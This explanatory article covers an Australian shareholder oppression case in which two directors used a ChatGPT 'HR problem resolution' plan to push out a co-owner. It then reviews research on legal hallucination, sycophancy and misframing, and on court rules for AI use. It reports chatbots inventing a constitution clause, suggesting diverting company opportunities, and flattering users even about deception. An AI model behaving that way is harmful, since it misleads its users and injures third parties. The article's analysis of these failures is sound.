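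Any two of the owners could outvote the third. WLLHLL said that since about April 2021 the owners had run the business under "Lanmar Principles", by which each owner would take part in management and they would consider each owner's efforts when deciding whether to divide profits unequally. Both sides accepted that the Principles were not legally binding.

In early 2025 Lanmar began preparing a bid for a large naval asset management project. During that work Drebber and O'Connor became dissatisfied with Landes's contribution. Cole and Cooper quote text messages in which Drebber and O'Connor told each other that Landes "needs to go" and was "a complete dud". The pair then consulted ChatGPT.

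### The "HR problem resolution" plan

ChatGPT generated a document titled "HR problem resolution", based on a framework called START. The judge found the framework "plainly directed to employee relations and not corporate governance". According to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, the document included a performance management plan for Landes.

Some of ChatGPT's suggestions went well beyond performance management. It suggested steering business opportunities away from Lanmar and towards companies that did not include Landes. Directors must not divert their company's opportunities for their own benefit, so this step could have put Drebber and O'Connor in breach of their duties to Lanmar. Cole and Cooper do not list it among the steps the two directors took. The plan's last step was to remove Landes from daily management and leave him "more of a passive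 shareholder".

*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also cited a clause of the company's constitution (its internal rules) that did not exist. Cole and Cooper do not mention this. If it is right, the directors could have caught the hallucination by checking the constitution. The plan's legal error would have remained even if the clause had been real, because the clause would not have made Landes an employee.

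Drebber and O'Connor presented the plan to Landes at a meeting and told him that the majority had no confidence in him. He replied in writing that he was a director and not staff, but they carried on.

Over the following months they hired people without involving him and held meetings about the company's growth without telling him. O'Connor demanded that he hand over Lanmar's accounting and payroll platform and told him not to give a presentation to a potential client. Drebber demanded that he give up all his financial responsibilities and told the company's bankers not to speak to him. Drebber also excluded him from the naval tender, saying the discussions would concern areas "into which you are not operationally integrated". That explanation became less convincing as the two men took more responsibilities from him.

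At a meeting in May 2025, they also repeatedly outvoted Landes on resolutions to defer dividends and bonuses, assess the directors' responsibilities and introduce incentives. The judge suspected that O'Connor had used ChatGPT to draft one of these resolutions, partly because it referred to a director as "he or she" when all three were men. The phrase is weak evidence because many human-written templates use it too, and the judge treated the use of ChatGPT only as a possibility.

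Justice Black found that the aim of holding back dividends was to reduce what Landes received. Drebber and O'Connor had said that Lanmar needed to keep cash because of the tender. A company bidding for a large contract may well have good reason to hold back dividends. Doing so normally leaves every shareholder without that income, including the directors who voted for it.

### Why a part-owner is not a member of staff

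An employee works for pay under the employer's direction. The employer can set targets, give warnings, change duties within the contract and, if it follows the law, dismiss someone who performs badly. An employee who leaves receives any unpaid wages and entitlements and usually has no money invested in the business.

Directors run a company by making decisions together as a board, and no director is another's boss. Each needs information about the company's affairs because each has their own legal duties, such as preventing the company from trading while it is insolvent. Landes would have found that duty hard to perform after he lost access to the accounts and the bankers were told not to talk to him.

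The shareholders of a private Australian company can usually remove a director by majority vote, unless the company's constitution or an agreement prevents it. Drebber and O'Connor controlled two thirds of the votes, so they may have been able to lawfully remove Landes from the board. But WLLHLL would still have owned a third of Lanmar. Employment law does not deal with that shareholding, and a plan for managing staff does not cover it.

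One person can be an employee, a director and an owner at once, and a business partner who resolves the employment issue may still lose under company law. In *WIJOAV Services Pty Ltd v Goldstone Private Equity Pty Ltd* (2025), Justice Jackman considered a private equity business whose two directors, Alexandra Commins and James Angelis, each held half the shares in its two companies. Angelis ended Commins's employment and used four resolutions to exclude her from management. Her investment vehicle won its oppression claim. Dundas Lawyers explain that even an equal shareholder can be oppressed if it lacks the power to stop the conduct.

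The two ways of seeing the Lanmar dispute lead to different questions at nearly every point:

| | ChatGPT's plan | A company lawyer's approach |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | How should a business manage an underperforming employee? | How can three equal owners keep working together, or part fairly? |
| Landes's position | A member of staff who answers to management | A director with a vote, whose company owns a third of the shares |
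| His performance | The main issue | A possible reason to part, but no reason to trap his investment |
| Main legal limits | Employment law | Directors' duties, the constitution and the law on oppression |
| The end point | No role in daily management, but still a shareholder | New terms that all three accept, or a fair price for the shares |

The published accounts do not reproduce Drebber and O'Connor's questions. The judge said only that they had "plainly directed questions to ChatGPT" and that its answers wrongly treated the matter as one of employment law. If they asked how to handle an underperforming colleague, the question already contained much of the error, since chatbots tend to accept a user's framing. ChatGPT is more to blame if they explained that Landes was a director whose company owned a third of the shares.

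### When exclusion becomes oppression

Section 232 of the Corporations Act 2001 covers how a company's affairs are conducted, particular acts or omissions, and shareholder resolutions. A court can intervene if any of these is contrary to the interests of the shareholders as a whole, or is oppressive, unfairly prejudicial or unfairly discriminatory towards one or more shareholders. Judges ask whether there has been commercial unfairness, which Justice Black described as a visible departure from the standards of fair dealing.

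Whether conduct was oppressive is a separate question from whether anyone broke the law. *Oppression is not unlawfulness* (Piesiewicz and Rallings, 2026) discusses a Federal Court decision that distinguishes oppression from breach of duty. The distinction helped WLLHLL because the Lanmar Principles did not bind anyone. WLLHLL could not have sued on them as a contract, but it could still argue that the owners had shared an understanding about management and dividends and that abandoning this understanding was unfair.

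Excluding someone from management is not always oppressive, but Justice Black said it may be if the people responsible also fail to make a reasonable offer for the excluded owner's shares. Shares in a private company can't be sold on a stock exchange, and few outsiders want to buy a third of a business that two other people control. Without a fair offer, the owner's money stays in the company while those two decide whether it ever pays a dividend.

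The last step of ChatGPT's plan would have put Landes in this position by leaving him as a passive shareholder. Under company law, this made a claim against Drebber and O'Connor much more likely to succeed, even though letting someone give up their duties but keep their shares might look generous in an employment dispute.

The judge found that excluding Landes and WLLHLL from February 2025, without a chance to withdraw WLLHLL's capital on reasonable terms, was oppressive. He also found the departure from the earlier understanding about dividends oppressive. He accepted that Drebber and O'Connor probably genuinely believed Landes was underperforming, but this did not change his findings. Good evidence of poor performance does much to justify dismissing an employee, but an owner who wants another owner out still needs to provide a fair exit.

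Landes proposed that the others buy him out for $8.1 million, six times earnings for the 2025 financial year, and they refused. Refusing that price was not unreasonable in itself. The defendants made their own offers between December 2025 and March 2026, but these required WLLHLL to transfer its shares immediately and Landes to resign immediately as a director, while payment would come in instalments.

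Justice Black held that these terms did not cure the oppression. For at least 18 months, WLLHLL would have carried the risk that the buyers could not pay, that the business performed badly or that someone manipulated its earnings. Landes would no longer have been on the board to watch the accounts. The offers might have looked different if the buyers had proposed to pay most of the money up front or to give security for the rest.

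### Why a receiver is selling all the shares

Once a court finds oppression, section 233 allows it to make any order about the company that it considers appropriate. According to Maddocks, the options include winding up the company, changing its constitution and making the majority buy out the minority.

WLLHLL mainly wanted a buy-out, which required a price for the shares. Each side called an expert to value them, and Justice Black rejected both opinions. Among other problems, the reports relied on unclear forecasts and did not deal properly with the risk of Lanmar's dependence on the naval contract. A buyer worried about a single large contract could easily insist on a lower multiple in Landes's proposed formula, and using five instead of six would have cut the price by $1.35 million.

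The judge could not order anyone to buy the shares because there was no reliable value for them. Without one, WLLHLL also could not prove that the defendants had offered too little, only that the payment terms were unfair.

The defendants had argued they could not afford a buy-out, but the judge said this would not have settled the question. In *WIJOAV*, the court did order a buy-out, and it chose as the buyer the side that could pay.

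In *Lanmar* the court appointed a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of property on the court's behalf, to sell all the shares together on the open market. A sale does not need an expert's valuation because a buyer sets the price. Selling the shares together should also attract more interest than selling WLLHLL's third alone, since the buyer gets full control and avoids the existing dispute.

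Under this order, the receiver is responsible only for the shares, and the existing management can keep running the business in the meantime. Justice Black warned that the court could put a receiver in charge of the whole business if the parties did not co-operate. Some reports describe the order loosely. The Lawyer Mag's headline has the directors selling the firm, and Lawyerly writes that a judge appointed receivers to Lanmar itself, which might suggest that the company had failed, although it was viable and profitable.

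He would otherwise have wound up Lanmar because the relationship between its owners had broken down. Section 461(1)(k) allows a court to wind up a company when it is "just and equitable" to do so. The sale avoids closing a company with about 40 employees. It is still a severe outcome for Drebber and O'Connor, who set out to remove one owner, because their own companies' shares must now be sold too.

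### What the advice changed

Cole and Cooper overstate ChatGPT's role when they call the treatment of Landes as an employee "the ultimate catalyst for the entire dispute". The text messages show that the other two wanted him gone before they asked ChatGPT anything, and *WIJOAV* shows that business partners can exclude one another without any reported help from a chatbot. Lawyerly is closer to the evidence in saying that the directors relied "in part" on ChatGPT's advice.

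ChatGPT gave two annoyed directors a named plan with a sequence of steps. It was written in the language of human resources, which can make pushing out a co-owner look like responsible management. Without the plan, they might have argued with Landes, complained about him for months or asked someone who knew company law. They might also have excluded him anyway, but less systematically. Cole and Cooper write that they acted in reliance on the plan, and several of their steps match its final aim of leaving him with no operational role. But some of those steps, such as telling the bankers not to speak to him, are obvious moves for anyone trying to take control of a company.

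The plan also left a record. Neely notes that the court worked from minutes and emails, and that the directors had shared the AI-drafted plan through private accounts. The plan's last step was to turn an active owner into a passive one, which makes it hard to argue that the exclusion happened piecemeal.

Justice Black said that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, and that the directors' research "did not extend to taking legal advice". He did not treat using ChatGPT as a wrong in itself. According to Neely, the Federal Court accepted in another 2026 case, about the board of the casino company Star Entertainment, that directors commonly use AI to get through their board papers. Directors remain responsible for their decisions, however. The New Zealand law firm Simpson Grierson reports that Chief Justice Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful"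 that the business judgment rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI tool's advice. That rule protects directors from claims of carelessness over informed decisions made in good faith. It would not have been a defence to WLLHLL's oppression claim, because oppression depends on unfairness.

A company lawyer consulted in early 2025 would probably have looked first at the share register and the constitution rather than Landes's performance. The Lanmar Principles already contemplated dividing profits according to each owner's efforts, so the three men could have used them to try to agree on a different split. If that failed, the lawyer could have explained that Drebber and O'Connor needed to make a reasonable offer, perhaps at a price set by an independent valuer. Cole and Cooper think such an offer, even one made after the exclusion had begun, might have cured the oppression and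 won the defendants the case.

That is plausible, but it assumes they could have paid. They told the court they could not afford WLLHLL's shares, and a lawyer could not have changed that. Legal advice might have led them to seek a loan, offer security for later payments or agree to sell the whole company, which was roughly the outcome of the lawsuit. It might also have persuaded them to put up with Landes.

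It also assumes that they would have listened. QLS Proctor's *The price of ‘free’ legal advice* (2026) describes an American case in which the client had lawyers and ignored them. The South Korean games company Krafton had bought a studio for US$500 million, plus up to US$250 million more if its next game sold well. When a large payment looked likely, Krafton's legal team warned that firing the studio's founders on a pretext would not cancel the debt and could lead to a lawsuit. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, turned to ChatGPT, and Krafton followed most of the plan it produced. A Delaware court ordered the company to reinstate the studio's head and gave the studio 258 more days to earn the extra payment. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026) reports that Kim's chatbot sessions helped show that the motive was money.

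No lawyer had warned Drebber and O'Connor, but Landes had told them in writing that he was a director and not staff. This was enough to reveal the main mistake in ChatGPT's plan, and they could have checked it with a lawyer before going any further.

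## Why do chatbots invent sources and misread disputes?

ChatGPT's plan for the Lanmar directors treated a part-owner as an employee and reportedly cited a clause that was not in the company's constitution. These errors have different causes. Inventing a clause is fabrication, which comes from the way a language model generates text. Treating a dispute between owners as a staffing problem is misframing, which can produce bad advice even when every source is real. Sycophancy is a separate fault that can make both harder to notice.

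### Invented cases and documents

A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it answers a question by predicting one word after another. This works well where text follows a pattern, and Australian case citations follow a strict one: the parties' names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. A model can easily generate a citation in that form, but the pattern does not determine which number belongs to which parties.

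*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays to explain why language models make up facts. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn, but a birthday is an arbitrary fact that a model can reproduce reliably only if it appeared often enough in the training text. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Case citations are probably similar, because lawyers cite a few famous judgments constantly and most others rarely.

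The same researchers asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different plausible title and a different year, all of them wrong.

Titles of workplace documents are even easier to imitate. "Vehicle & Operating Cost Policy", from Ba's list, is a natural name for a company document, and there is no public register to check it against. Unless Ba uploaded Sterling Parts's files, a chatbot could only guess what they contained.

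Invented references can also be partly real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier research on academic references in which models often attached real authors' names to made-up titles. It also suggests that models fabricate more when they have little training text on a subject. They may therefore fabricate more on Australian law, which has far less text than American law, although the research was not about legal citations.

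Developers train a model further after the first stage, partly to reduce such errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Human raters can add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

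*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT gives false case citations in American legal documents. The study tested eight versions of its model, each once the default for free users, on the same 92 drafting prompts. It checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At that rate, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one false one, if the errors are independent.

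*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) takes these figures as evidence that the problem is not fading with newer models. That is too pessimistic for the period as a whole, because GPT-5.1's rate was only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. The newest model tested was from late 2025, so the test cannot show how often 2026 models invent cases.

### Answers that please the user

After the first stage of training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes, so the method can reward agreement even if nobody intends it to.

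*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. More worryingly, in 14.7% of cases the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. A litigant who disputes an unwelcome answer about the law could get a more welcome but less accurate one.

Other studies test whether a model approves of what the user has done, which is closer to the Lanmar directors' situation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more than the humans did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing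 to apologise or change their behaviour.

One test for sycophancy gives a model the same conflict from each side's point of view. A sycophantic model tells both people they are not in the wrong, which *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation. Landes might have received an equally supportive plan if he had asked instead.

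Chatbots often become more sycophantic when they have a record of the user's earlier conversations, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). This could matter in a legal dispute, where someone may use the same chatbot for months.

None of these experiments involved litigants, and developers have since replaced many of the models. The measured rates also vary a lot between models and types of conversation. The experiments still provide a sound basis for Judge Symons's warning about sycophancy, but they can't show that a chatbot flattered Ba, whose conversations nobody has published.

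### The right answer to the wrong question

Even a chatbot that doesn't flatter its user can misread a dispute, because it works from the question and facts the user supplies. Laypeople often don't know which facts matter. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 Chinese undergraduates two minutes to read about a civil case, then had them describe it from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key facts. The other eight included 68.1%, in descriptions that were almost as long. The sample is tiny, and real litigants know their own cases better than these students did, but they may still leave out a fact because it seems unimportant.

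A lawyer can ask for facts that a client leaves out. When the researchers gave three advanced models descriptions with essential facts missing, the models pointed out the gap only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. In more than a third of cases they went straight to predicting the verdict.

The researchers then told ten models to ask questions when they needed more information, and compared their predictions with the courts' verdicts. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.431 on incomplete descriptions, 0.518 after asking questions and 0.646 when it had all the facts from the start. In a separate comparison, questions that failed to bring out the crucial facts lowered its score to 0.386. Telling a chatbot to ask questions first may therefore help, but only if its questions bring out those facts.

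American lawyers noticed the same weakness in newer chatbots. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) wrote questions based on 65 court cases about people who had received legal help from non-lawyers. They put the questions to 23 models, and four lawyers reviewed 40 of the conversations. The lawyers complained that the chatbots did not ask for necessary facts and accepted the user's view of the problem.

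One example closely resembles the Lanmar plan. Users facing foreclosure asked how to stop the sale of their home, and models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested options such as filing for bankruptcy. But stopping the sale was not necessarily what the owners needed. A foreclosure lawyer said the most important task was to understand their finances, whether they had alternatives, and whether delay would do them any good. They might, for instance, have used the delay to sell the house themselves at a better price.

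Four lawyers are too few to establish how common this is. The test also used prompts fixed in advance, so a chatbot that asked a good question never got an answer. But the lawyers' complaint is consistent with the Chinese results, and with the argument in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) that a model may accept a layperson's mistaken legal premise and build its whole answer on it.

A referral to a lawyer would give the user another chance to discover the mistake. Escher and colleagues found some kind of referral in 81% of responses, but in only 38.8% of those from OpenAI's "chat-latest" model. Referrals were less common after the first exchange in a conversation. The researchers conclude that newer models refer users to lawyers less often, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05). They have stronger evidence that newer models are more willing to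 give legal advice.

### What search can and cannot check

Many chatbots can now search the web, and specialised legal tools search databases of judgments and statutes. Searching helps a great deal. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 American legal research questions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement set by practising lawyers and its sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly with search tools and 8.7% without them.

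In 4.3% of all attempts, the answer met every legal requirement and failed only because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. Far more often, the answer lacked something the lawyers considered necessary, such as a controlling case or the central conclusion. So by 2026, bad sources were no longer the main reason good models with search tools failed such questions.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and found that 27 did better with a search tool and six did worse.

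A case found in a database exists, but it may not support the user's argument. Earlier commercial tools often gave wrong answers even though they searched legal databases. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of test questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%.

A search can also return the wrong version of the right statute. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cited law that was later amended or repealed. In one of their examples, a woman claimed her dead sister's social security payment. The law at the time gave siblings no right to it, but a model that used the current version answered that she should win. A chatbot could likewise apply current law to the estate of a man who died in 2005.

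A public search also cannot find private evidence. No legal database could have shown Ba whether he had a copy of EV-014, or shown the son what happened to his father's will.

### How accurate is the legal advice?

The law firm Allens (2025) ran the most relevant test for Australian readers, in which 23 senior lawyers marked answers to questions of Australian law. Other recent tests cover American, Thai and Colombian law. They include Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which compared AI products with practising lawyers, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

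| Test | Questions | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allens | 30 on Australian law, each asked three times | 7 models, April 2025 | The best models averaged at least 8 out of 10 on only 6 questions |
| Vals AI | 200 on American law | ChatGPT and three legal tools, July 2025 | AI products 74–78%, lawyers 69% |
| Drozdov and colleagues | 413 on American law | 13 models from 2026, with search | Best model fully correct on 42.9% |
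| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 500 on Thai law | 33 models, with search | Best model 7.78 out of 10 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 305 multiple-choice | Models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7–90.5% correct |

Allens's Australian test used models such as GPT-4o, OpenAI o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. The tested models had already clearly improved on those in the firm's 2024 test, so their failure rate of four fifths is not a reliable guide to how current models would do on such questions.

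The scores also depend heavily on how answers are marked. Vals AI gave partial credit, with half the weight on accuracy, and by that measure every AI product beat the lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Drozdov and colleagues also calculated a partial-credit score, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 85.4%, twice its score when only fully correct answers counted. Their ranking doesn't include human lawyers, who might also have missed a required point on many questions.

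For someone without a lawyer, the stricter score is probably the better guide. An answer that is 85% right could leave out the one rule that defeats the claim, and a layperson is unlikely to notice. A lawyer could use the same answer as a good first draft.

Accuracy also varies by subject. In the American test, the models did worst on family law, with an average of 14.9% of answers fully correct. In the Colombian test, they did relatively well on labour law and worst on procedural and administrative law. If the pattern is similar in Australian law, a chatbot might have explained Ba's rights as a worker better than what to do about a notice to produce.

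These tests mostly measure how well a model answers a question that someone has already framed properly. The Lanmar directors could have used a model with an excellent score and still received a plan for managing staff. Allens says the models of 2025 often had trouble identifying the right legal context without detailed prompting. But a user can't write a detailed prompt about shareholder oppression without some idea that oppression is the issue.

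### Asking a chatbot to check itself

A chatbot can't reliably confirm that a case is real without searching for it. Asking it to check a citation mostly repeats the original prediction, so a citation that looked likely when the model generated it will probably still look likely. The answer has some value, because models can partly distinguish recalled facts from guesses.

Liu and colleagues measured this by planting errors in excerpts from American legal documents. GPT-5 without search found 58.2% of the errors, but only 36.9% of the passages it flagged were wrong. With search tools, it found 84.4% of the errors, but the share of flagged passages that were false alarms was almost as large. Claude Opus 4.8, working through a coding program with search tools, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but missed more than a third of the errors.

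Search can even lead a chatbot to mistake a real case for a fake one. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free American database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two thirds of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter.

Asking a different chatbot is only a little better, because different models can share the same mistakes. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three older models on hard American cases and found that the models agreed with one another more often than with the court. Similar training may explain this. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 accounts of AI legal advice on Reddit and found that a minority of users compared several models. Others acted on advice because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them.

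Opening the judgment and reading the relevant paragraph is slower, but it tests both whether the case exists and whether it helps.

### Which chatbots were these?

The three rulings provide little evidence of how today's systems perform. Judge Symons did not identify the tool Ba used, and no tool is named in the published account of the son's case. The Lanmar directors used ChatGPT, but the reports of their case do not include which version they used, whether it could search the web or whether they paid for it.

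Those details could matter because Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, a top model for paying users, gave legal advice far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, the free default in July 2026. The Lanmar directors consulted ChatGPT in early 2025, before any model in the 2026 American research test came out. Repeating their questions under the same conditions would now be hard, because companies withdraw some models after a few months and can change the safeguards around those that remain.

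## What do court rules require of someone who uses AI?

Australian courts let people use chatbots to prepare a case, within limits that vary by court. The courts that decided the three July cases each have their own rules. Two other courts that hear similar disputes also have their own: the Federal Court of Australia, where workers can also sue under the Fair Work Act, and the County Court of Victoria.

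The NSW rules are the oldest and strictest. Chief Justice Bell issued them in November 2024 and amended them in January 2025, shortly before they took effect. The amended text is the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), known as SC Gen 23. Bell (2025) later invited lawyers to comment on it by 18 December 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance from UNSW Sydney's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, described it as "currently under review" on 9 June 2026.

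The other four courts published their rules within eight weeks of each other in 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) is dated 16 April. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued its practice note, SC Gen 25, on 14 May, and the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (FCFCOA) issued its practice direction, PD-AI, on 29 May. The County Court of Victoria had issued its note, PNCCV 1-2026, by 9 June. That note closely resembles SC Gen 25, judging by the summary in Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026).

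Practice notes do not have the force of law, but judges can consider them when managing a case or deciding who pays costs, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*. NSW went a little further by also changing its civil procedure rules to reflect parts of SC Gen 23. Those changes took effect at the same time as the January amendments, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' notice about the amendments, *AI Practice Note* (2025).

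All five sets of rules apply to people involved in a court case. None would have applied to the Lanmar directors when they asked ChatGPT how to deal with Landes, because nobody had sued yet. SC Gen 23 would have forbidden them from later using ChatGPT to write affidavits for the lawsuit.

The courts also define AI differently. SC Gen 23 excludes software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or helps with formatting. It also excludes search engines that return a list of websites, but it covers those that give a personalised answer in text, which probably includes the AI summary at the top of a results page. The FCFCOA applies its rules to AI in any everyday software, whether or not the maker calls it AI. It also requires a certified translator or interpreter for foreign-language material, so a litigant there cannot rely on machine translation alone.

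### Written argument and evidence

All five courts allow AI in written submissions. They differ more over evidence, disclosure and the consequences of misuse:

| Court | AI in evidence | When to tell the court | Consequences named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court | Allowed, if the statement reflects the witness's own knowledge | At the outset for some evidence, otherwise when asked | Costs orders, and questions about legal or professional duties |
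| Victorian Supreme and County Courts | Allowed with particular caution, in the witness's own words | When asked | Costs orders; lawyers may also face their regulator |
| FCFCOA | Allowed with caution, in the witness's own words | When asked, but experts must always disclose | Disregarding the material, costs or another penalty, referral to a regulator |
| NSW Supreme Court | Banned from generating the content of evidence, though preparatory work is allowed | Affidavits must state that AI did not generate their content; submissions must state that the author has checked the references | None |

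A court can order costs even if its practice note does not mention them, so the blank in the NSW row does not rule out a costs order. The FCFCOA's list of examples is also incomplete. It does not mention dismissal, but Ba lost his claim under a different rule.

The "own words" requirement matters to people who write poor English. A worker might tell a chatbot what happened and ask it to turn her account into a polished affidavit. In NSW she may not use AI even to rephrase her evidence, although she can use a spelling and grammar checker. The Victorian courts and the FCFCOA do not ban rephrasing outright, but a heavily rewritten account would no longer be in her own words. The Federal Court requires an affidavit to reflect the witness's own recollection, knowledge or experience but does not mention the witness's own words, which arguably leaves room for some polishing.

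The courts also differ on pictures and recordings. The FCFCOA forbids people to use generative AI to modify, enhance or fabricate them. The Federal Court accepts AI-made images in "highly special circumstances" if they are clearly labelled.

In NSW, expert witnesses need the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of a report. The application must name the program and version, explain the benefit of using it and list the documents the expert wants to upload. If the court agrees, the expert must normally keep a record of the prompts and attach it to the report. Litigants without a lawyer must tell any expert they hire about these requirements.

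### When to disclose AI use

Suppose a worker asks a chatbot to total the hours in 200 pages of rosters, then relies on the total when she swears an affidavit about unpaid overtime. In the Federal Court she must disclose this, because AI has analysed information on which she bases a statement of fact. She must briefly state at the start of the affidavit where and how she used AI.

In the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (FCFCOA), a person who uses AI does not have to disclose this unless asked. The same is true in the Victorian courts, but there the person must be prepared to identify which parts of a document AI produced. The FCFCOA's rule differs from the Federal Court's, which is awkward because a worker can often bring the same Fair Work Act claim in either court.

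In the NSW Supreme Court, using a chatbot to add up the worker's hours might count as preparatory work, since the court allows AI to summarise and review documents. Her affidavit would still have to state that AI did not generate its content. To attach a table of hours that the chatbot had made for the case, she would need the court's permission, which it gives only in exceptional cases.

The Federal Court says it requires disclosure to stop judges and opponents from being misled about how someone prepared the evidence, and to gather information for later reviews of the practice note. In its earlier guidelines, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2024) encouraged people without lawyers to disclose AI use in any document because it thought this would help a judge assess how much law the person knew. SC Gen 25 replaced those guidelines and dropped the suggestion.

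Disclosing AI use can help a judge, because a fluent submission can otherwise lead the judge to overestimate how well its author will cope with questions at a hearing. But as AI spreads through word processors and search engines, a general duty to disclose would soon apply to almost every document and give the judge little help.

The commission notes that the Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration of AI use, while courts in New Zealand and Singapore ask about it only when they need to. When the Federal Court of Australia consulted on its own rules, the Law Society of South Australia wanted mandatory disclosure and restrictions like those in NSW. The Law Society of Western Australia opposed both.

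SC Gen 23 has a better rule for submissions. An author who has used AI must state in the document that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant, and must state the same about references to evidence. This discloses the use of AI and makes the author take responsibility for the result. The statement does not guarantee that the references are correct, as Buschman's certificate in the Fair Work Commission showed.

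### Why a second chatbot does not count as a check

Every court expects people to check that the authorities they cite exist and support the argument. SC Gen 25 is the most explicit about how to check. Under it, asking an AI tool whether a case is real is not enough, and neither is using one AI tool to confirm what another has produced. The County Court has adopted the same rule.

The practice note describes AI as unable to critically examine the patterns it finds in data, and a second chatbot has the same weakness. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 missed some planted errors even when it could search, which supports the court's caution.

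SC Gen 25 permits people to check citations against original sources stored inside an AI tool. Some legal research products combine a chatbot with a database of judgments. A litigant using one can check a citation by opening the full judgment and reading the relevant paragraph, but reading only the chatbot's summary is not enough. The court also recommends free sources: AustLII (an online database of Australian judgments), the official legislation websites and Law Library Victoria.

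The other courts are slightly less strict about using AI for checking. In NSW, verification must not rely "solely" on generative AI; Bell added the word "solely" in January 2025. The FCFCOA likewise tells people not to rely only on generative AI for fact-checking and proofreading. The Federal Court does not forbid the practice, but warns that a chatbot, if asked, may say that information is accurate when it is wrong.

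In practice these differences are small. A litigant in Sydney may use a second chatbot to look for mistakes, but she must also do some checking without AI, most obviously by looking up each case. A litigant in Melbourne could probably do the same, provided she did not treat the chatbot's answer as verification. The Victorian version is easier for a layperson to follow because she does not have to decide how much of the checking AI can do.

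Even when a lookup confirms that a case exists, SC Gen 25 still requires the content to be current, complete and applicable to the jurisdiction. A genuine English judgment on an English statute, for example, may be of no use in Melbourne. The FCFCOA adds that nobody should assume a tool is reliable because it is paid or private.

### What must stay out of a chatbot

The courts distinguish between public AI, which anyone can use online, and closed AI, whose terms keep information private and out of the training data. SC Gen 25 tells people not to enter anything confidential or sensitive into a public tool. For a closed tool, they must read the contract or privacy settings and satisfy themselves that the information will stay secure.

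When a court compels a party to hand over documents, the other side may normally use them only for that case. The FCFCOA and the NSW Supreme Court therefore ban people from entering these documents into any AI tool unless strict conditions are met, including that the supplier keeps them confidential and does not train a model on them. The same ban covers documents produced on subpoena and information under a suppression order. The FCFCOA warns that many tools may not offer the necessary assurances.

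In the Federal Court, the restrictions also cover privileged information, such as a lawyer's confidential advice to a client. The court admits that a person may find it "quite difficult" to be certain that a closed tool limits the use of documents, and suggests that this difficulty may influence whether people use AI in litigation.

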